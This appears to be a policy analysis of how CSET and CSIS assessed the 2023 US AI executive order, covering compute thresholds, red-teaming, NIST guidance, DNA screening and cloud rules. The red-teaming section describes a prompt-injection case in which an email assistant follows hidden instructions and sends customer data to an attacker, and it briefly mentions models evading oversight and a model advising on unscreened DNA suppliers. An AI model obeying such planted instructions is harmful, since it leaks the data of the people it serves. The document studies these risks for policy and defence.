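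Toner and Fist still doubted that a compute threshold could be "a complete solution" in the longer term, since new approaches to AI might use computation differently or need less of it. Besides benchmarks and integration into society, participants in their workshops discussed measuring a model's financial cost or energy use. A regulator could set a very high compute threshold and use the other criteria to cover more models, or start with a broad definition and let companies show that they should be exempt.

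They also left open how to treat narrow models such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. The order partly addressed this by setting a lower threshold for biological models because of their risks, even though they used far less computing power than frontier models.

### Why officials chose a number that no model met

CSET was right that no known model met the threshold. According to an administration official, it was meant to miss current models and probably catch the next generation. Paul Scharre, executive vice president of CNAS, who attended a White House briefing before the order's release, relayed this to Henshall.

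Computation suits that purpose because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, lists this as one advantage of using computation. Regulators can also check the figure afterwards, and the cost of large training runs keeps small companies and universities out of scope. *Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls computation the most suitable metric currently available for identifying general-purpose models that deserve further scrutiny.

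Neither of CSET's suggested additions works before training. Nobody can benchmark a model before it exists, or assess its role in society before people use it. The order required companies to report planned training, so that part of the requirement needed a trigger that could be estimated in advance, such as computation. Benchmarks could have extended the requirement to finished models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. CSET's proposal therefore makes sense as a supplement to the computing threshold, which is how its staff presented it.

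Scharre called computing power a "crude proxy" for a model's capabilities, which were what policymakers cared about. But he also said that experts did not know how to define the models dangerous enough to qualify, so officials had no good measure to use instead.

### The incentive to stay below the line

Divyansh Kaushik, then at the Federation of American Scientists, warned in the same article that companies might try to build equally good models with less computation than the threshold. He thought this more likely if reporting put their trade secrets at risk.

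Toner and Fist had raised a similar problem. American financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000, so some customers split a large payment into several smaller ones. An AI developer could likewise look for creative ways to account for its computation. But Toner and Fist linked this danger to "stringent" requirements, and the order mandated only disclosure. A company would probably not weaken its best product to avoid disclosure unless it feared a leak.

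Developers could easily have counted selectively to stay under the threshold, because the order did not say what to count. The text in the Federal Register refers only to a model "trained using" more than a given quantity of computing power. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds*, there is no agreed standard, and most estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the stage when a model learns from a huge body of text, leaving out test runs and later refinement. The European Union's AI Act also counts refinement and the computation used to generate artificial training data.

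Public estimates show no cluster of models just under the threshold. Among models released while the order was in force, the highest estimate in Epoch AI's table is 5 × 10^25 operations, half the threshold, for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The estimates are rough and some models have none, so this is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that companies kept models below the threshold to avoid reporting.

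### How soon models would reach the threshold

Henshall, citing Epoch, reported that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with about a fifth of the computing power specified in the threshold, and that the computing power used to train AI models had doubled every six months for the previous decade. At that rate, growing fivefold from GPT-4's level to the threshold would take about 2.3 doublings, or 14 months.

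If the count starts from GPT-4's release in March 2023, a model should have reached 10^26 operations around May 2024. Starting from the article's publication in November 2023 moves that date to January 2025, the month of the repeal.

Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 was the first model to cross the threshold. *Compute-intensive models*, a public data table, dates it to 17 February 2025, four weeks after Trump revoked the order, and estimates that training took 4.6 × 10^26 operations, based on a cluster of 100,000 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, that would take about 134 days, so most of the training probably happened while the order was still in force. The reporting requirement covered training in progress, so xAI may have had to report this run, but whether it did is not public.

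The trend in Henshall's article held up well. Grok-3 came out 23 months after GPT-4 and used about 22 times as much computation, which is a doubling roughly every five months. The threshold went unmet for longer than 14 months because no developer is known to have released a model of intermediate size. Grok-3 then used more than four times the threshold amount.

### Which models have crossed it

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for some of the best-known large models.

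| Model | Developer | Release | Estimated training operations | Epoch AI's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | High precision |
| Grok-3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | High precision |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative |

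Epoch AI later revised its view of GPT-4.5. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 report by Laura Caroli, cites an Epoch count from May 2026 that puts three models (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) above 10^26 operations and about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. Epoch estimates that the largest known training run, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations.

The estimate for GPT-4.5 could move across the threshold because developers often publish too little to calculate training compute directly. In those cases Epoch AI may infer it from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Only someone with access to the company's records can verify the number as easily as supporters of compute thresholds say. The reporting requirement would have given the government that access.

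The count of three is probably too low for the same reason. *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031*, a speculative post on the forum LessWrong, guesses that the largest models of 2026, probably including Anthropic's Mythos 5, used about 1.3 × 10^27 operations, thirteen times the threshold.

Forecasters had expected more models to qualify. Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave a range of 45 to 148 by the end of 2028. Secrecy may explain much of the gap so far, but according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, developers have also used a great deal of computing power for experiments on how to train more efficiently. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5.

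### Is computation still a useful proxy?

CSET staff had predicted that risky models would exist below the threshold. Improvements in algorithms make this more likely every year. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the computing power used for training every nine months. At that rate, the three years after Biden signed the order would bring four doublings, or a factor of 16. An ability that took 10^26 operations to train in October 2023 would take about 6 × 10^24 in October 2026, far below the threshold.

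Growth in spending causes the opposite problem. As more companies can afford 10^26 operations, a fixed threshold comes to cover models that are no longer at the frontier. A regulator concerned with a fixed level of risk would need to lower the number over time, while one interested in the frontier would need to raise it. The order required Commerce to update the number regularly but did not specify which goal to follow. CSET's contributors had asked Commerce to make that choice.

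A threshold could also move automatically. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* examined a rule covering any model trained with at least a tenth of the computing power of the largest training run so far. In the median forecast, this rule would cover a steady 14 to 16 models, while the number above a fixed threshold would keep growing. The rule is close to the frontier definition that Toner and Fist preferred.

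Reasoning models are harder to fit into any such rule. Developers train them to work through a problem at length before answering, which uses more computation each time the model is run. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with members of Google DeepMind, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o1. GPT-4o scored 48% on a difficult science test and 50% on a set of hard mathematics problems, while o1 scored 77% and 95%. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of the computation used to pretrain GPT-4o, although the writers were not certain that OpenAI had built o1 from that model.

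A simple total counts that last tenth like any other, even though it produced most of the improvement. The total also leaves out what happens at run time, such as longer reasoning or access to a web browser and coding tools. It can also miss distillation, in which a small model is trained to imitate a large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training computation. For reasons like these, an analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign-policy think tank, calls models "a decidedly suboptimal regulatory target".

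The Epoch AI piece predicted that new capabilities would keep appearing first in the models that use the most computing power. It suggested that regulators continue to use computing power to choose which models deserve scrutiny, alongside tests of what those models can do. CSET staff had asked for much the same combination in 2023.

Anthropic's Mythos, released to a restricted group in April 2026, offers some support for this view. Caroli's CSIS report describes how Mythos's reported ability to find thousands of software vulnerabilities led the White House to consider reviewing powerful models before release. If the LessWrong guess about the scale of these models is roughly right, a threshold of 10^26 would have covered Mythos. CSET's criticism has held up as an account of what the threshold misses, but it does less to show that the threshold was the wrong place to start looking.

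### Did CSIS assess the threshold?

Lewis, Benson and Frank did not mention the threshold in their CSIS commentary. They described the reporting requirement as applying to "any foundation model that poses a serious risk" to security, the economy or public health. A reader could reasonably have concluded that developers had to report if their model was dangerous, when in practice the interim test was the amount of computation.

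CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) analyzes a late Biden administration rule on exporting AI chips, which used the figure of 10^26 operations to define the frontier. The paper explains that this was ten times the level of models such as GPT-4. It criticizes the rule at length for its effects on allies but does not discuss whether 10^26 was a sensible threshold.

Caroli, a former senior fellow at CSIS's Wadhwani center, did take up the question in 2026, under the heading "Are Fixed FLOP Thresholds Future Proof?" (FLOP stands for floating-point operation. In her executive summary she defines the plural as operations per second, which measures speed, but the thresholds for models count total operations.) She thought it important that governments be able to raise or lower their thresholds. If models at 10^26 operations ran for months without serious incidents, the frontier might move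 to 10^27. If smaller models gained frontier capabilities, policymakers might want to cover those too.

Caroli pointed to the EU's AI Act as one solution. Its main threshold is 10^25 operations, but the European AI Office can also designate a model below that threshold as a systemic risk. She suggested that legislators in Michigan consider a similar power. This is again an argument for refining thresholds, and it concerns laws still in force or under discussion. About the order itself, she wrote that its threshold "remains the reference point of most U.S. state bills". She was crediting the order with influence, without saying that officials had chosen the right number.

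### Where the figure survives in law

California first tried to use the figure in a 2024 bill, SB 1047, which would have covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost at least $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In a passage that Caroli quotes, he warned that focusing on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. CSET staff had expressed the same worry about the order. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replied that thresholds were a sensible first step, and that a policy without them would be too burdensome to be practical and would punish startups.

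Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter law with the same threshold, on 29 September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, found that both laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Both count the computing power used for later modifications as well as for the original training, which settles a question the order left open. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities.

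Each law also classes developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue as "large" and gives them extra duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Smaller developers above the compute threshold still have to publish a report when they release a model. A bill in Massachusetts uses the same figures, while one in Michigan uses the cost of computation instead.

Kaushik's concern has also come up with California's AI safety law, which uses the same threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports that some observers expect companies to stay just below 10^26 operations, or to arrange their business to keep revenue under $500 million.

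California's Department of Technology may recommend updates to the definition, but the legislature would have to pass them. New York's law gives regulators direct power to make rules. Neither state uses benchmarks or integration into society to cover smaller models. The EU's AI Act comes closer to what CSET staff had in mind, because the criteria for designating a model in its Annex XIII include benchmark results and the number of users.

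## What did they say about red-teaming?

The order required developers to tell the government how any model above the compute threshold had performed in red-team tests. The CSIS authors called red-teaming a "major element" of the order but gave it only a few sentences. CSET staff wrote about it six days before Biden signed the order, advised NIST on it three months later and were still studying it in 2026. They worried most that people would conclude too much from a test result.

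### A duty to report, not a duty to pass

The order directed NIST to write guidance on red-teaming and required developers to disclose results, but it did not require any company to run or pass a test. NIST's guidance would still have had legal weight, because the text in the Federal Register called for results from "relevant" tests "based on guidance developed by NIST". NIST's definition of red-teaming would therefore shape what companies reported to the government, and anyone who advised NIST on that definition would indirectly influence those reports.

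The order gave officials no power to hold back a model that did badly in red-teaming. The Arms Control Association's *Biden Issues Executive Order on AI Safety* suggested that large customers such as the Defense Department might refuse to buy such a model, a weaker form of pressure that would give developers a commercial reason to care about safety. That could work for government buyers, but section 4.2 did not require companies to show their results to anyone outside the government.

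### The sentence CSIS quoted

In the CSIS commentary, Lewis, Benson and Frank described red-teaming as "stress-testing programs for potential holes or safety oversights". They noted that the G7's guidance for AI developers, released the day the order was signed, also called for it. They did not discuss who should do the testing or how much a good result would prove.

Their account of the disclosure duty, including the prediction that companies would complain about trade secrets, relied on a sentence they attributed to the order. But the sentence comes from the fact sheet that accompanied the signing, the White House's *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They mention the fact sheet elsewhere in their commentary and were writing within days of the signing, so they probably worked from it and not from the full text.

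| | White House fact sheet | Final text of the order |
|---|---|---|
| Test results to share | "all red-team safety tests" | Relevant tests based on NIST's guidance; until that existed, any tests on four listed subjects |
| Other information to share | Notice of training and "other critical information" | Current and planned training, security measures, control of the model weights, and steps taken to meet safety objectives |
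| Effect on release | Measures "will ensure" that systems are safe before companies make them public | No condition on release |

The word "all" in the fact sheet makes the biggest difference. Suppose a developer's red team found that its chatbot gave worse medical advice to some ethnic groups. The company would have had to report this under the fact sheet's wording, but not under the order's interim rule, because discrimination was not among the four subjects the rule listed. Once NIST had issued its guidance, whether the company had to report it would have depended on whether that guidance covered bias.

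The fact sheet also described something close to a duty to pass red-teaming tests, which the order did not contain. The CSIS authors did not repeat that claim, but they expected the order's requirement to make developers think harder about the effects of their products. That forecast is somewhat weaker under the order's actual text, because a company did not have to disclose findings outside the listed subjects.

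### How CSET defined the practice

Jessica Ji, an analyst on CSET's CyberAI Project, wrote *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, which CSET published on 24 October 2023. She started from a contest that the White House had co-hosted that August at DEF CON, a hacker conference. Thousands of people signed up to attack eight language models with prompts. They tried, for example, to make a model insist on a wrong answer to a math problem or reveal a fake credit card number.

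Ji traced the term "red-teaming" from Cold War military exercises to cybersecurity, where a red team imitates a real attacker trying to break into a building or network. Writing clever prompts is a more limited exercise, and she noted that some experts thought it closer to stress-testing software than to traditional red-teaming. CSIS also used "stress-testing" in its definition a week later, so that definition is close to the narrow usage Ji was criticizing.

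Ji objected that this usage left out the many AI systems that do not work with language, and that it favored safety (reducing harm from misuse or malfunction) over security (defending against attackers). Hackers might steal a model and remove its controls, extract data it can reach through a plug-in, or tamper with its training data. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had published accounts of red-teaming that included attacks on the models themselves, but she pointed out that other companies might lack the money or security experts to do the same.

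For these reasons, she wrote, a model that a company has red-teamed is not necessarily both safe and secure. She warned regulators that if they treated red-teaming as a synonym for testing and failed to agree on a definition, companies would find a testing requirement "wide open for interpretation". She wanted a shared definition that covered both safety and security, and saw red-teaming as one phase of a longer search for faults.

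The order's definition only partly met her request. It was broad enough to cover both safety and security, but none of its examples involved an attacker stealing or sabotaging the model. Companies had to report separately on how they protected their training process and weights. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), an academic study, welcomed much in the order's aims but called red-teaming "strikingly vague" at that level of description.

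### CSET's advice to NIST

In December 2023, NIST (2023) asked the public for help with its assignments under the executive order. Its questions about red-teaming included what the tests miss, who should be on the team, whether small organizations could afford them, and whether to test models, systems or deployments. CSET (2024) replied on 2 February, drawing on Ji's article.

#### What to test

CSET advised NIST not to limit red-teaming to prompts. It wanted adversarial tests at four levels: the model, the system built around it, the interaction between the system and its users, and the setting where an organization deploys it. It asked NIST to prioritize weaknesses in systems and deployments, especially those the US government might use, because experts had documented these weaknesses less well than those in models.

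An example from a later post, CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design*, shows how a narrower test could mislead. Suppose a company connects a language model to its email and private files to create an office assistant. A red team tests only the model, asking it in hundreds of ways to disclose confidential information. The model refuses every time, so the team reports no problem. An attacker then sends the company an email containing hidden instructions. The assistant reads the email as part of its normal work, follows the instructions and emails customer data to the attacker. The red team's result was correct for the model, but it missed the danger created by the assistant's access to email and files. If the team had tested the deployed assistant, as CSET recommended, it could have sent such an email itself.

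#### Who should test

CSET distinguished three red-teaming arrangements. A developer's own employees can design and run the tests, the developer can design them and have outside experts run them, or an independent organization can design and run them, with the developer only providing access. CSET wanted all three for foundation models, frontier models and safety-critical systems.

This went well beyond the order, which did not require independent testing. There is a good case for combining the approaches, because employees know the model best but may be reluctant to look for faults that would delay its release, while outsiders have less to lose by finding them. However, CSET did not answer NIST's question about whether smaller organizations could afford red-teaming, and three rounds of tests would cost more than one.

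CSET also thought the choice of testers should depend on the risk. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, it suggested including specialists, partly to find out whether expert knowledge made the difference between a harmless and a dangerous use. If a trained virologist can get a workable plan from a chatbot but a beginner cannot, the model has not removed the need for expertise. CSET noted that much of the necessary knowledge in fields such as nuclear security may be classified or concentrated in the federal government. For discriminatory outputs, it wanted testers from the groups likely to be affected, though it conceded that recruiting and training them could take a lot of work.

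CSET also recommended building dedicated facilities for testing foundation models, and protecting the logs of red-team exercises. A log of prompts that defeated a model's safeguards would help anyone trying to defeat them again.

#### What to report after release

Section 4.2 asked for test results but not for reports of harm once a model was in use. NIST had asked separately about errors and incidents, and CSET, whose staff returned to the subject later, answered that the United States would probably need several reporting systems:

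- Mandatory reporting produces consistent records, but it is a burden and adapts slowly to new kinds of incident.
- Voluntary reporting is more flexible, though companies may leave out what they would prefer not to disclose.
- Citizen reporting, by outsiders acting as watchdogs, is quick to set up and good at catching new harms, but its quality varies most.

Under CSET's proposal, developers would track errors internally and would have to report only serious or new ones to the government. CSET wanted officials to judge seriousness by more than the intensity of the harm, so a fault that does slight damage to very many people over a long period could also be serious.

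CSET's comment also made more ambitious proposals. It called for professional associations to run whistleblower protection programs, and for talks on an international AI body modeled on the Financial Action Task Force, which publicly lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. The AI body would list companies as well as countries, with a "black" list for those that had a documented history of unsafe behavior and resisted change. CSET made these firm recommendations in its own name, although it says it does not advocate for policies.

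### Frontier risks or everyday harms?

Other organizations took clearer positions. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, in its reply to the same request (IAPS (2024)), urged NIST to include "adversary simulation", in which testers imitate determined, well-funded attackers to look for ways to cause a catastrophe. *Recommendations for Using Red Teaming for AI Accountability* (2023), from Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, focused more on fairness and public trust. It warned that if testers have no agreed definition of fairness, people will argue about whether an observed outcome was unfair.

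CSET's comment named frontier models among the systems that needed independent testing and treated weapons risks as a matter for specialists. It also asked for affected communities to be involved and said that minor harms could be serious if they were widespread. Its most detailed advice on red-teaming concerned security weaknesses in AI systems that organizations had already deployed, which affect ordinary business software as much as frontier models. Asking for all of this at once carries some risk, since a small team that tests for all of it may not test any of it thoroughly. But on balance the advice would have made frontier testing considerably stronger than the order required.

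CSET's comment largely omits loss of control. The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model mentioned evading human oversight, and its interim list of topics for testing included self-replication. CSET discussed neither. It wrote that an AI system can "intentionally" cause harm but did not explain whether it meant the system's intention or a user's. NIST is partly responsible for the omission, because its own list of risks did not mention deception or self-replication either.

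CSET advised NIST on how to make red-teaming more informative, but did not discuss the requirement in section 4.2 that companies disclose their results.

### What NIST produced

NIST released several AI resources on 26 July 2024, 270 days after the signing. According to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024), they included the final version of the Generative AI Profile, a companion to NIST's risk framework, and Dioptra, free software for testing AI against attacks. NIST also released a first draft of AI 800-1, the guidance that it tied to the order's instruction on red-teaming. It received comments from more than 70 experts, according to its *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), and issued a second draft on 15 January 2025, five days before the repeal.

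The second draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), separates two activities that people often call red-teaming. Developers first measure what a model can do on dangerous tasks. They then use red teams to find out whether an attacker could get past the safeguards. NIST advised developers to:

- consider a red team's expertise and its independence from the developer;
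- give the team a defined goal and at least as much information as an attacker would have;
- compensate for any shortage of time or resources, for example by giving the team extra access to the model;
- consider waiving terms of service and legal liability that might stop the team from succeeding;
- consider testing the model without safeguards, with them, and inside a larger system.

The draft separately suggests using cybersecurity red teams to address the risk of theft. Its advice on levels of testing and on security is close to what CSET had recommended, but NIST heard from many people, so the overlap does not show that CSET influenced it. NIST asked for less independence than CSET, which had wanted a separate test by an outside organization, and listed independence as a factor in choosing a team.

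The draft is also narrower in subject, covering deliberate misuse and expressly leaving out accidental harms to public safety. It therefore excludes everyday problems such as false medical advice from a chatbot, although other NIST guidance deals with some of them. It also seems to exclude cases where a model escapes its developer's oversight without a human attacker.

NIST does not appear to have published a final version of the guide. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner 2024), updated in March 2026, mentions no draft later than January 2025 and describes the guide as an active project as of August 2025. If a draft did not count as guidance under section 4.2, the interim list of four subjects remained in effect until Trump revoked the order.

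The repeal did not remove the documents. NIST kept the comment period open until 15 March 2025, and the second draft and the notice announcing it are still on its website. But Trump's replacement order (Federal Register, 2025) directed his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the old one. Shaundra Watson of the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, told the privacy association IAPP that finished work would probably stay in place unless agencies replaced it (*Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*). NIST had planned to post the public's comments on its page *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, which now contains only a sentence recording the order's repeal. Developers can still follow the draft guidance voluntarily, as before.

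### How much can a red-team result show?

Usage moved away from the broad definition that Ji had wanted. CSET staff returned to DEF CON in 2024 and reported in *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) that most people there used "AI red-teaming" to mean attacking a language model with prompts. Security testing of the model and its surrounding software had become a separate category. The contest had also become more rigorous. Participants had to show that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

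Randomness also makes it hard to interpret a red-team test that finds nothing. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer in one of every 1,000 attempts. A red team that makes 100 independent attempts has about a 90% chance of seeing no dangerous answers (0.999^100 ≈ 0.905). It would need about 3,000 attempts to reduce that chance to 5%. Even this is optimistic, because a real attacker learns from each failure instead of trying prompts at random.

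After a December 2024 workshop with participants from government, universities and industry, CSET staff wrote in *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025) that red-teaming "can prove that a weakness or vulnerability exists" but cannot guarantee that none does. They added that a result may stop being accurate when the developer changes the model or its safeguards. To learn more from each exercise, they suggested testing the model both with and without safeguards to see what the safeguards contribute, and measuring how much a successful prompt has to change before it works on a different version of the model. They also wanted a body such as NIST to publish a list of best practices, or at least keep helping experts agree on some.

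The results of red-teaming also depend on who does it. CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations* cites a RAND Corporation study in which teams planned biological attacks, some using a language model. The participants' expertise affected the quality of the plans more than access to the model did. A developer could therefore get a reassuring result by choosing inexperienced testers, even without meaning to.

Automation removes some of that variation but introduces other errors. *AI Red-Teaming Design* examined 23 red-teaming resources and related tools in 2025. Of the 18 that could run tests directly on a model, more than half used an AI system to judge whether the answers were acceptable. None of the tools provided explicit infrastructure for human scoring, and their documentation did not discuss how reliable the AI judges were. If the judge misses a harmful answer, the summary statistics will count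 that answer as a success for the safeguards.

These weaknesses would have affected the reports that the order required. In *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports*, Ji and Shea-Blymyer presented interviews with 17 practitioners at DEF CON in 2026 and found that reporting was still inconsistent. The practitioners agreed that a report should include the threat the team had in mind, its methods, the harms it produced, and information that helps developers fix them. Section 4.2 of the order required companies to report results and the measures taken in response, but did not itself require details of the threat model or method. Without those details, an official could not have told whether a model with few reported failures was safer than its rivals or had faced an easier test.

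The same problem is likely to arise in newer arrangements. In 2026 Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to let the government evaluate unreleased models for cybersecurity risks, according to the press appearances listed on CSET's *Jessica Ji* page. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* reports that Trump's Executive Order 14409, issued the same year, aimed to expand voluntary oversight of frontier models without requiring a license or advance clearance. Officials who test models directly can choose some of the methods, but if they find nothing, they still won't know whether they looked in the right place.

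## Did their commentary dwell more on security and competitiveness?

CSET's commentary dwelt more on security and competitiveness, by a simple count of its publications. Of ten about the order or closely related topics, six dealt mainly with biosecurity, cloud computing or visas, and one with the frontier-safety provisions. CSIS published too little to show a pattern, and its main commentary gave more space to Congress, industry and foreign governments than to either group of provisions. Neither center wrote much about loss of control.

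### Counting the publications

The count covers publications from the signing on 30 October 2023 to the repeal on 20 January 2025. A publication is clearly about the order if its subject is the order itself, or a rule, draft or request that an agency issued under it. Each publication appears once, under the provision it discusses most, or under general implementation if it covers many.

CSET has seven clear cases: the tracker by Kinoshita and colleagues, blog posts on section 4 and on biosecurity, a 2024 biosecurity follow-up, and comments to NIST, the White House budget office, and BIS (on the cloud rule). CSIS has one, the commentary by Lewis, Benson and Frank.

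Four more cases are borderline. In January 2024, CSET advised BIS on export controls for AI chips (CSET, 2024). That subject predates the order, but CSET linked part of its answer to the order's aims. CSET's *Comment on DHS’s Proposed Rule Modernizing H-1B Requirements* (Koslosky, 2023) responded to a visa proposal made before the order was signed. In December 2024, CSET answered a NIST request about AI and biological risk. The fourth case, from CSIS, is Gregory Allen's interview with Ben Buchanan, which covered AI policy generally.

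| Main subject | CSET, clear | CSET, borderline | CSIS, clear | CSIS, borderline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Biosecurity | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cyber and cloud | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Talent | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Government use of AI | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| General implementation | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The count leaves out remarks to journalists (including Toner's to TIME), events with no published text, and op-eds in other outlets. In one of those op-eds, which CSET lists alongside its work on the order, Emelia Probasco and Dewey Murdick wanted regulation to reach beyond major companies and government users. The count also leaves out a CSET report on government hiring, because the order was only that report's starting point.

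The sample is small and probably incomplete, so the classification of a single document can affect the comparison. CSET's comment to NIST is counted under frontier safety, although red-teaming was only the first of its six topics. The post on section 4 is counted under general implementation, but the longest of its six observations concerns the compute threshold. Moving that post to frontier safety would give that category as many documents as there are clear cases on biosecurity.

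Other reasons for the tilt have little to do with CSET's priorities. Six of its ten publications were replies to government agencies, which chose the subjects. The frontier-safety provisions were also a small part of the order. *By the Numbers* (2023), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), counted 150 requirements in the order, only a handful of which applied to the most capable models. One in ten of CSET's publications dealt with these provisions, which is not obviously less than their share of the order. However, BIS asked for public comment on the reporting requirement in September 2024, and CSET seems not to have replied.

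### Biosecurity

Both centers singled out the order's rule on synthetic DNA. CSIS called it an "important new requirement" in an area that many experts saw as "the most likely near-term risk from AI". CSIS did not dispute the experts' ranking, and it ranked no other danger.

Laboratories routinely buy custom DNA from commercial suppliers. Some viruses can be rebuilt from their genetic sequence alone, so a supplier that fills every order could unknowingly help someone make one. Screening means checking the sequence, the customer or both before shipping. The executive order gave the White House science office 180 days to write a screening framework, and researchers with federal funding would then have to buy from suppliers that followed it.

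Until then, screening had been voluntary. In *NOTEWORTHY* (2023), an annotated version of the order from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Bill Drexel wrote that about four-fifths of suppliers did some form of it. An attacker therefore had to find a supplier that didn't, and Drexel mentioned a study in which a language model advised users on which companies were unlikely to check.

CSET's biosecurity experts supported the requirement, and most of their questions were about making it work. CSET asked:

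- which sequences the framework would cover, since lists of dangerous sequences are incomplete and a capable attacker can get around them;
- whether officials would update it as technology changed and as tests exposed weaknesses;
- whether it would cover benchtop synthesizers, machines that let a laboratory make DNA without ordering from a supplier;
- how industry's advice could shape the framework, when the consultation and the drafting were due within the same 180 days.

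AI makes the first problem harder. The CSET experts distinguished chatbots, which might help someone gather information and plan an attack, from biological design tools such as AlphaFold, which predict or design molecules. Someone could use a design tool to alter a dangerous sequence just enough that it no longer matched the list. The experts were more cautious in assessing chatbots, writing that the risk "should be evaluated in the context of the existing risk landscape".

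By June 2024 the science office had published its framework, and CSET held a webinar on the results. According to CSET's follow-up post, Steph Batalis of CSET said that deciding where to draw the line between safe and dangerous sequences was "a really big question". Another panelist, Sarah Carter, pointed out that suppliers had little guidance on which customers had a legitimate use for a flagged sequence. All three panelists also wanted studies of biological risk to compare what people can do with and without AI tools. Otherwise, researchers might blame a chatbot for information that anyone could find in a library.

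### Cloud customers and cyber defense

CSET's post on section 4 described the rules for cloud companies as "more aggressive than many CSET researchers expected", especially the duties concerning foreign resellers, and said companies might find identity checks "a tough pill to swallow". CSIS's commentary did not discuss the cloud rules.

CSET's comment on chip controls in January 2024 shows how its staff weighed such rules. American export controls barred sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent computing time on those chips in another country. BIS asked whether it should close this gap. CSET recommended against restricting American cloud companies, for several reasons:

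- BIS had already dealt with the most worrying route, Chinese-owned data centers outside China, in October 2023.
- The number of Chinese customers using American providers for this purpose was probably small.
- Microsoft, Amazon and Google had about two-thirds of the world market and could lose business to foreign rivals. India's Yotta had already ordered 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.
- Chinese developers would turn to Chinese chips, giving that industry more customers.
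- The United States would lose information about what Chinese developers were doing.

CSET added that cloud companies could instead report how much Chinese customers used the controlled chips, which would help officials measure China's progress. Toner similarly argued for the reporting requirement on the grounds that government should be better informed, but this proposal would provide information about a foreign rival.

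Three months later, Feldgoise and Dohmen advised BIS to postpone AI reporting under the cloud rule and to narrow the rule's definition of a model with potential for malicious cyber activity. They thought the definition might cover any model that could write code, as most recent language models could.

In the CNAS annotations, Tim Fist saw a gap in the order's interim test, which applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and on a very large cluster. A foreign developer could avoid reporting by training on a smaller cluster for longer.

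In section 4.3, on cyber defense, Biden told the Defense and Homeland Security departments to run a pilot project using AI to find and fix weaknesses in government software. CSET's contributors were "excited to see this" and expected both departments to learn a lot from it. The CSIS authors also welcomed the use of AI to fix software, which fitted the administration's existing cybersecurity strategy. These measures involved the government using AI rather than overseeing its developers.

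### Visas and the government's own use of AI

The CSIS commentary called the order's plan to modernize visas "a welcome improvement" but "not a game changer" without a higher cap for highly skilled applicants. It argued that many leading researchers already wanted to work in the United States, but faster processing would not help those for whom no visa was available. Sam Howell of CNAS made the same point in more detail and asked Congress to raise the cap on H-1B visas for science and engineering experts.

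CSET's contribution on talent was Koslosky's comment on a proposal to change the rules for H-1B workers and make the F-1 student visa more flexible. CSET had studied the subject for years, including how many foreign students stay in the United States after earning a doctorate, and would probably have commented even if Biden had never signed the order.

CSET had more to say about the order itself when it came to government use of AI. In December 2023, Baker, Hoffmann and colleagues (2023) submitted the center's comment on a budget office draft that told each agency to appoint a chief AI officer. They thought these officers would have too much to do and too little power. An officer with no say over budgets might be unable to stop a risky project, so they wanted the officers to have the authority to approve new AI investments. They also wanted officers at large agencies to have no second major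 job, and they proposed extra safeguards for uses such as gunshot detection by the police and AI that controls emergency broadcasts.

CSET's comment treats AI largely as a problem of public administration. CSET advised agencies to start from their needs and ignore "hype", and asked for public records of each system's purpose, cost and risks. This focus doesn't fit very well under either frontier safety or security. In the comment, CSET applied its expertise in staffing, procurement and incident reporting to ordinary government systems.

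### Allies and the European Union

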